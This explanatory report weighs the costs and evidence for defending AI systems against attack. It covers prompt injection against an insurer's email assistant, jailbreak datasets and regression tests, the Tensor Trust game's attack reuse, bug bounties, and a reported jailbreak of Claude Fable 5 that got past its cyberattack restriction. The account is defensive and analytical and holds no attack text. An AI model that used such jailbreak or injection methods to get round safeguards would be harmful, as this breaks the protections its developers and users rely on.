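Some assessors do not use monetary values. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) compares defences against prompt injection by a severity score out of 10 and a rough cost level. Securing the steps that lead up to an attack lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.5. Securing the steps in which the system acts lowers it to 5.3. Securing both also gives 5.3, but its cost range starts higher. A buyer cannot tell from these ratings whether a drop of 2.2 points is worth the price.

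### When attackers change targets

These calculations treat the number of attacks as fixed, but a blocked attacker may switch to another attack. Suppose a thief can enter a building by either of two doors and steal $100, and closing a door costs $40. If the thief picks a door at random and gives up if it is closed, closing one door saves $50 on average, for a net gain of $10. If the thief instead uses whichever door is open, closing one saves nothing and the owner loses $40. Closing both costs $80 and saves $100, so the owner should close both doors, or neither if the budget is only $40.

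Between these extremes, closing one door pays if fewer than one in five of the thieves who find it closed go to the other.

When attackers switch to another kind of attack, they do little harm if the new attack costs the owner less than the old one. In the budget example, each injection attempt costs the firm an average of $1,000, and each attempt to evade the fraud model costs $150. If D led all 200 injection attackers to try fraud instead, fraud losses would rise by $30,000 and injection losses would disappear, so D would be worth even more. The robust fraud model (B) is riskier. If it led 100 of the 1,000 fraud attackers to target the email assistant instead, injection losses would rise by $100,000, which is more than B saves. With D in place, they would rise by only $30,000.

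Economists study such situations as Stackelberg games, in which a defender commits to a plan and an attacker sees it before acting. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) applies to AI a family of these games in which the defender has too few resources to protect every target and may choose at random which ones to protect. In the example of the doors, suppose $40 pays for a guard who can stand at either one, and the owner tosses a coin each night to choose which. A thief who knows about the coin but not how it landed fails half the time, so the guard saves $50. The same approach would work for staff who check a random sample of outgoing mail, but not for retraining a model, because that protection can't be moved from one class of attack to another.

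Attackers can also respond by trying harder. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add an attacker to Gordon and Loeb's model who buys as many attempts as the likely gain justifies. With G the gain from a breach and c the cost of an attempt, the attacker gives up only if the chance of success per attempt is at or below

1 − e^(−c/G)

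If an attempt costs $10,000 and a breach is worth $100,000, this threshold is 9.5%. Above it, a partial defence can attract more attacks:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts the attacker buys | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.9 | 93% |
| 24% | 3.7 | 63% |
| 9.5% | 0 | 0% |

A defender who expected 1.9 attempts throughout would predict that the first improvement reduces the chance of a breach to 40%, not 63%.

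This also breaks the 37% rule. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, where the defender stands to lose $100,000, the best choice is to deter the attacker completely or spend nothing. By their formulas, a defender whose system starts out 79% vulnerable should spend about $90,000. At 81%, deterrence would cost more than the loss it prevents, so the defender should spend nothing.

Other models give partial spending a better press. In Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, attacker and defender race to find the same flaw. The defender can pay to find flaws sooner, at a rate m, or to repair the damage faster after a breach, at a rate μ. Searching stops being worthwhile for the attacker when

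m × μ ≥ attacker's gain per month × search productivity / cost of search

Suppose the right side is 4, and the defender takes an average of one month to find a flaw and one month to repair a breach. The attacker then wins the race half the time, and the system spends an average of 15 days under the attacker's control. Doubling the speed of either finding or repair reduces the attacker's chance to 29%, and doubling both deters the attacker. Finding flaws twice as fast cuts the average time under the attacker's control to about nine days. Repairing twice as fast cuts it to about four, because faster repair also shortens the breaches that still happen.

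Deterrence may still cost too much. Majumdar and Chavan show that, when repair speed is fixed, full deterrence is best only if raising m by one costs no more than the defender's monthly loss divided by twice the right side above. For a loss of $40,000 a month, the limit is $5,000. If raising m by one costs somewhat more than the limit, the defender should buy some protection and accept some attacks.

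So the recommended split can be all or nothing in one model and a compromise in another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) divides a fixed budget between prevention and detection, and concludes that detection should get nothing against a sufficiently capable attacker, because detection makes extreme losses worse in its model. All three results follow from assumptions about how attackers respond, not from observations of real attackers. They still suggest a practical check. Before buying a defence, an owner can list what the people it stops could do next and what that would cost.

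### Choosing without reliable probabilities

If a firm cannot say how likely poisoning is, it may prefer a rule that relies less on probabilities. Suppose the larger firm considers three possible futures. In the first, nobody tries to poison its data. In the second, somebody tries once every ten years. In the third, nobody tries to poison its data, but evasion attempts quadruple to 4,000 a year. Its best guesses at their probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%.

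The table gives the yearly cost of each choice in thousands of dollars, including both spending and remaining losses. Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best affordable choice would have cost in the same future.

| Choice | No poisoning | Poisoning attempts | More fraud | Expected cost | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 260 | 510 | 710 | 295 | 710 | 170 |
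| C and D | 290 | 340 | 740 | 315 | 740 | 150 |
| B | 365 | 615 | 590 | 389 | 615 | 275 |

Among the affordable choices, D by itself minimises the expected cost, B by itself minimises the highest cost, and C with D minimises the highest regret.

The expected-cost rule makes the fullest use of the firm's beliefs, and over many small losses it should leave the firm richest. Under this rule, the firm would add C only if the chance of the poisoning future were above 15%. However, the rule treats a 1% chance of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $50,000, which makes sense only if the firm could survive the larger loss. At the original estimate of 0.02 attempts a year, the chance of a successful poisoning within ten years is nearly 10%, and C would reduce it to 2%. If a $5 million loss would bankrupt a firm, the firm could reasonably buy C even if C did not pay for itself on average.

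Worst-case rules need no probabilities, which makes them attractive against a capable enemy. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025), which studies another Stackelberg game, argues that overestimating an attacker may make a defence less effective overall, but the damage will not exceed what the defender planned for. Underestimating an attacker can have severe consequences. In the table, this caution is expensive, since B costs the firm $105,000 a year more than D in the future it considers 90% likely. The rule's result also depends on which futures somebody thought to include. Without the one in which fraud quadruples, the rule would choose C with D.

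Minimum regret is a compromise that favours C, because C costs little if the firm doesn't need it and saves a great deal if it does. But regret depends on the list of options as well as the list of futures, so adding a defence nobody intends to buy can change the choice between the others. A supplier who helps draw up the list of options could exploit this.

A firm can use different rules for different attack classes. Expected cost suits evasion, where losses are frequent, individually small and easy to count. For an attack that could ruin the firm, it makes more sense to first set a limit on the probability of ruin, such as 2% in ten years, and then find the cheapest way to stay within it. Regret is most useful for deciding whether to buy a cheap defence against an attack of unknown frequency.

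In this example, two of the three rules recommend D, and they differ only on whether to spend $30,000 a year on C. The only reason to buy B is a possible rise in fraud, which the firm would see in its own records, so it can wait to buy B until fraud rises. Waiting is a poor plan for poisoning, because the first attempt the firm notices may be the one that costs it $5 million.

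## Measuring recovery and revising the choice in use

Some attacks will still succeed after the insurer has bought its defences. For each one, the insurer can record how long staff took to notice, how much performance the system lost, how long the repair took, and whether the same attack still works afterwards.

### From break-in to repair

The definition of resilience as performance averaged over time combines detection, depth and repair. If performance drops by a fixed share and returns to normal when staff finish the repair,

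share of performance lost = depth × (time to detect + time to repair) / length of the period

A 40% drop in performance for 6 hours of a 720-hour month reduces the month's performance by 0.33%. A 10% drop that nobody notices all month reduces it by 10%, or 30 times as much. Recording detection and repair times separately also helps show where to spend money. If staff took five of the six hours to notice the 40% drop and one hour to fix it, halving the detection time would save two and a half hours, while halving the repair time would save only half an hour.

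Detection times are easy to underestimate because the average leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed. The insurer can avoid this by planting harmless test injections at known times. If it plants 20 and the log team notices 14 within a month, it should report "70% within a month" rather than the average detection time for those 14.

Average performance doesn't distinguish a short outage from a long, mild slowdown. *RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025) presents software that also calculates the lowest point, the length of each dip and the level that performance returns to. Its example, which compares four classifiers that identify gases in a pipeline while the sensors slowly degrade, shows that a more elaborate score can mislead. One classifier never updated, and its accuracy stayed below 80% throughout. Yet it scored highest for "antifragility", which measures how much better a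 system handles each dip than the last, whatever its overall level. A classifier that kept adapting, and was far more accurate, scored lowest. With a different method for detecting dips, the adapting classifier had only one dip and so got no score. A buyer should therefore ask for the performance curve before accepting any summary of it.

### Recovery in simulation

Few organisations publish their recovery times, so most of the evidence comes from simulations. Cadet and colleagues simulated attacks on computer networks that software agents defended. They measured how well the agents protected the network, not how well an AI model resists attack, but the comparison between watching and repairing also applies to AI systems. The table gives the number of times an attacker disrupted a critical server, averaged over 100 simulated attacks.

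| What the defending agent does | Successful disruptions |
|---|---|
| Collects alerts only | 964 |
| Cleans machines that run suspicious programs | 837 |
| Chooses its own actions after training | 99 |
| Same, but responds at once to any sign of a break-in | 29 |
| Same, and also sets up decoy services | 2 |

The agent that only collected alerts did worst, because the attacker could disrupt the same server repeatedly. The insurer's log team would be in a similar position if it could write reports but not suspend an account or switch off the assistant. The exact ratios mean little outside the simulation, where every defence faced the same type of scripted attacker, whereas a human attacker might learn to recognise the decoys.

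An average over many attacks can also hide a minority that cause larger losses. For the trained agent without the extra rules, 16% of attacks caused a peak loss about twice the average. Cadet and colleagues suggest that operators investigate such a group separately, since it may need its own defence.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tests an AI system that keeps power lines from overloading. The attackers could falsify the measurements the system received but could not alter the grid itself. The researchers averaged results over 35 simulated episodes of up to 28 days. Random errors, and an attack that made small changes at every step, mostly left the system with over 90% of its normal reward and survival time. A third attacker, which had learned when and how to attack, reduced both to below 30% of normal.

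The recovery measures barely reflect this difference. Tjhay and colleagues define restoration time as the time from the lowest reward after an attack to the highest reward that follows. It averaged 43 hours under the learned attacker and 39 hours under the attack with small changes. The learned attacker also caused the fewest dips per 1,000 steps. This is probably because a blackout ends the episode, so the worst failures have no recovery to measure. The insurer would make the same mistake if it averaged repair times over only the incidents it repaired.

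Recovery time also depends on what has to recover. When Tjhay and colleagues timed the recovery of the grid's physical state instead of the reward, it took 88 hours under the learned attacker and 38 under the other. Similarly, an email assistant could be answering mail again within an hour while staff are still tracing the files it sent out.

Their measure of total lost reward fails one of Kott and Linkov's checks, which is that stronger attacks should normally lower a resilience score. As the chance of a new random error at each step rose from 20% to 100%, the loss went from 47 to 146, then 55, 111 and 78. Chance could explain much of this with 35 episodes, but a buyer still could not use such figures to rank systems.

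Recovery also takes effort, which a success rate doesn't measure. In *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), researchers gave ten AI systems 400 simulated household tasks, such as fetching and moving objects, and disturbed some of the runs. The paper defines recovery cost as the extra planning, movement and risk needed to get back on track, relative to the work that remained. In successful runs it averaged 11.6 without disturbances and 36.3 with them. Two systems completed almost the same share of tasks (56.3% and 55.8%), but their recovery costs were 57.3 and 11.9. An owner who pays for every call to a model, or whose robot might break something while retrying, should prefer the second system.

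Recovery cost alone is also not enough to judge resilience. The system with the lowest cost, 6.5, completed only 38.5% of its tasks. Improving one aspect of recovery also tended to worsen another. For example, a change that raised completion under stress from 83% to 92% nearly tripled the recovery cost. The disturbances were not deliberate attacks, so the figures may understate the cost of recovering from an attacker who strikes again during the repair.

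### How much performance a defence restores

A different measure compares performance with and without a defence while the attack is still going on. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, use it to test agents that control simulated robots by predicting how their surroundings will change:

recovery score = (defended performance − attacked performance) / (normal performance − attacked performance)

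If an agent succeeds 90% of the time normally, 30% under attack and 60% under attack with the defence, the defence recovers 30 of the 60 percentage points lost, for a score of 0.5. A score of 1 means the defence fully restores normal performance, and a negative score means it lowers performance further. The score is unreliable when an attack does little damage. If an attack only lowers success from 90% to 88%, a defence that recovers one point also scores 0.5, even though a gain that small could easily be chance.

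Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of cleaning up the agents' camera images. Compressing the image and smoothing it restored the most performance against fixed attacks, but they restored much less when the attacker adapted to them. Adding random noise lost less of its benefit, mainly because it had restored little to begin with. A supplier could therefore make the weakest of the three look best by advertising only its small drop under adaptive attack. The same defence worked much better on some tasks than on others. Smoothing helped an agent slide a plate but did little for one balancing a pole, probably because it blurred the thin pole.

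The timing of an attack affected how much damage remained after it stopped. When attacks targeted their internal predictions, the four agents averaged 0.73 on a performance scale of 0 to 1 if the attack covered the first half of a run, and 0.80 if it covered the second half. Both attacks altered the same number of images. These agents carry a memory from one moment to the next, so an early error can distort later decisions. Early damage also has more time to affect the score, which may explain part of the gap. An email assistant with long-term memory could have a similar problem, so repairing it should include checking its memory for anything the attacker left.

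### Whether the same attack works again

A repair that blocks only the exact wording of an attack may fail as soon as someone rephrases the attack. The best field evidence on this comes from Tensor Trust, a game in which players wrote instructions for a language model that guarded a virtual bank account, and tried to talk their way into other players' accounts. Each player could read every attack on their own account. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed all 563,349 recorded attacks, including tests players ran on themselves. When the victim of a breach returned within a week, they changed their defence 78% of the time. Attacks from the same family then succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often, compared with the trend for other defenders.

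This is encouraging evidence that people can repair a defence once they see what broke it. It probably overstates what a firm could achieve, because a player's defence only had to recognise one access code, whereas the insurer's assistant has to keep handling thousands of ordinary letters after each repair. The game also ran in 2023 and early 2024, mostly on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model.

The records also helped attackers. Within a week, victims had used against somebody else 10% of the attacks that broke their own defence, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks they had not received. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether security tools should describe the technique without showing the full text of the attack. The insurer therefore has a reason to limit who can read its attack log, though the staff who do the repair need the full text.

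*Rapid Response* (2024) presents a benchmark for repairing defences after jailbreaks succeed. Testers give each defence a few successful jailbreaks, then measure how often new attempts by the same method succeed. They also try altered versions, as a real attacker would. The researchers compared five ways of using the examples, with a language model generating many similar jailbreaks from the few observed. Most of the defences improved when given more real examples, and the strongest defence gained the most from the generated ones.

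Fast patching still depends on detection. If a jailbreak's uses are spread evenly over 30 days and the developer notices it on day 10, even an instant patch comes too late for a third of them. An attacker who shares nothing and uses a jailbreak once may never give the developer an example to work from.

An owner can also keep old attacks and run them again after every update. 0DIN's *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports such a test on three successive Anthropic models. The test found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Claude Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because 0DIN lost access to the model before finishing the test. 0DIN also sells a tool for this kind of testing. The decline is large enough to suggest real progress against known attacks, but results against new attacks could differ.

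### What bug bounties reveal about repair times

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, in practice reveal mostly rewards and rules, though they ought to be a good source of repair times because each report and fix has a date. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compares seven AI developers. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, while DeepSeek had no programme. Google paid for some prompt attacks and for reports of model theft but excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic's top reward has since been $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

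According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks that concern weapons of mass destruction only from approved researchers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Those researchers can't publish their findings without the developer's consent, which is probably why repair times rarely become public. Davies describes finding attacks on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers and working with the companies to fix them, which at least confirms that reports lead to repairs.

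The insurer cannot repair a model it rents, so it depends on the developer to fix flaws quickly. Before it signs a contract, it can ask for the dates of past reports and fixes. It should also measure how quickly it can contain an attack without help, for instance by withdrawing the assistant's permission to send mail. If containment takes ten minutes, a two-week wait for the developer's repair is inconvenient but doesn't let the attacker keep stealing files.

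### Changing an estimate in the light of experience

Suppose the insurer bought the mail filter from the earlier example, which should stop nine in ten of the injections that would otherwise succeed. In the filter's first year, staff learn of ten injections able to hijack the assistant, of which the filter stopped only six. The filter may be worse than expected, or the insurer may have been unlucky.

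Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the two sources of evidence. A simple version treats the earlier estimate as a number of imaginary observations. Because the supplier's attacks differed from real ones, suppose the insurer counts the 10% miss rate as two misses in 20 attempts:

revised miss rate = (2 + 4) / (20 + 10) = 20%

The filter now prevents an estimated £16,000 of the £20,000 annual loss, down from £18,000. Staff time costs £10,000, so the filter is worth at most £6,000 a year instead of £8,000. If the supplier charges £7,000, the insurer would now be right to cancel the filter, although buying it was the right choice at the time.

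The answer depends on how much weight the insurer gives the supplier's test. If the supplier tried 1,000 attacks and the insurer counts all of them, the revised miss rate is 10.3% and the filter is still worth its price. If the insurer ignores the test and starts the count at half a miss and half a catch, a common neutral choice, the rate is 41%. The number of attacks in the test is a poor guide to how much weight it deserves, because 20 attacks that resemble messages in the insurer's inbox are better evidence than 1,000 that don't.

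Unnoticed attacks bias the result in the filter's favour. The filter logs everything it stops, but the insurer learns of a miss only if someone discovers it. Counting six more, unnoticed misses would raise the revised rate to 33%. A firm with poor detection will therefore tend to overrate its filters. Older observations should also count for less, since attackers change their methods and suppliers update their products.

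### Have scores predicted breaches?

A test deserves more weight when similar tests have predicted events well. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, come closest to measuring this, though for ordinary use rather than attacks. Before releasing a new model, their team at OpenAI had it write the next reply in conversations that users had held with an existing ChatGPT model. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted them again in real conversations after the release.

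Over 60 forecasts covering three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A harder test is whether the forecasts beat the assumption that rates will not change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results. These forecasts were closer than the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. Among the categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer in 8 of 11. In the largest error, the team predicted 1.7 cases of one behaviour per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

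The same paper also assessed OpenAI's usual evaluations, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave and so are closer to an attack test than to ordinary conversation. When the real rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these evaluations predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulated conversations. So a test made of hard cases can be a poor guide to everyday failures. It might still predict breaches well, since attackers also look for hard cases, but Williams and colleagues did not test that.

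The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a system behaves in use. It mentions error-prone models that had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable models.

Claude Fable 5 is one case that does involve attackers. Cor E's blog post *Claude Fable 5 Was Jailbroken in 48 Hours* reports that outside testers spent 1,000 hours on the model before its release in June 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reports that somebody got past the restriction on cyberattacks within days. On 12 June Anthropic disabled the model, citing a US government directive on export controls, and 0DIN names the public jailbreak as the immediate cause.

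The test result may have been correct. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and described this one as potentially "narrow". Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak in the 1,500 combinations they tried on the model that summer. If Anthropic is right, the testers correctly measured resistance to universal jailbreaks, but a jailbreak of a kind they were not counting led to the product's removal from the market. A firm that had chosen Fable 5 for its excellent score would still have lost the model.

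There is even less evidence about whole organisations. None of the studies described so far follows firms after they buy defences, so none shows whether those that chose by scores lost less than those that relied on their staff. If 20% of firms suffer a serious breach each year and choosing by scores would reduce that to 15%, researchers would need about 900 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to assign firms to the groups at random, because a firm that measures its defences probably manages its security better in other ways.

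The insurer can at least collect its own evidence with little effort. Before each purchase, it can record what its staff would have bought, what the calculation recommends, and the number of successful attacks forecast by each method for the coming year. It should count successful attacks the same way before and after the purchase, as Williams and colleagues did, so that a change in the count reflects a change in security. A few years of forecasts would probably not prove which method leads to better choices, but they would show whether either consistently underestimates the number of successful attacks, and by roughly how much.
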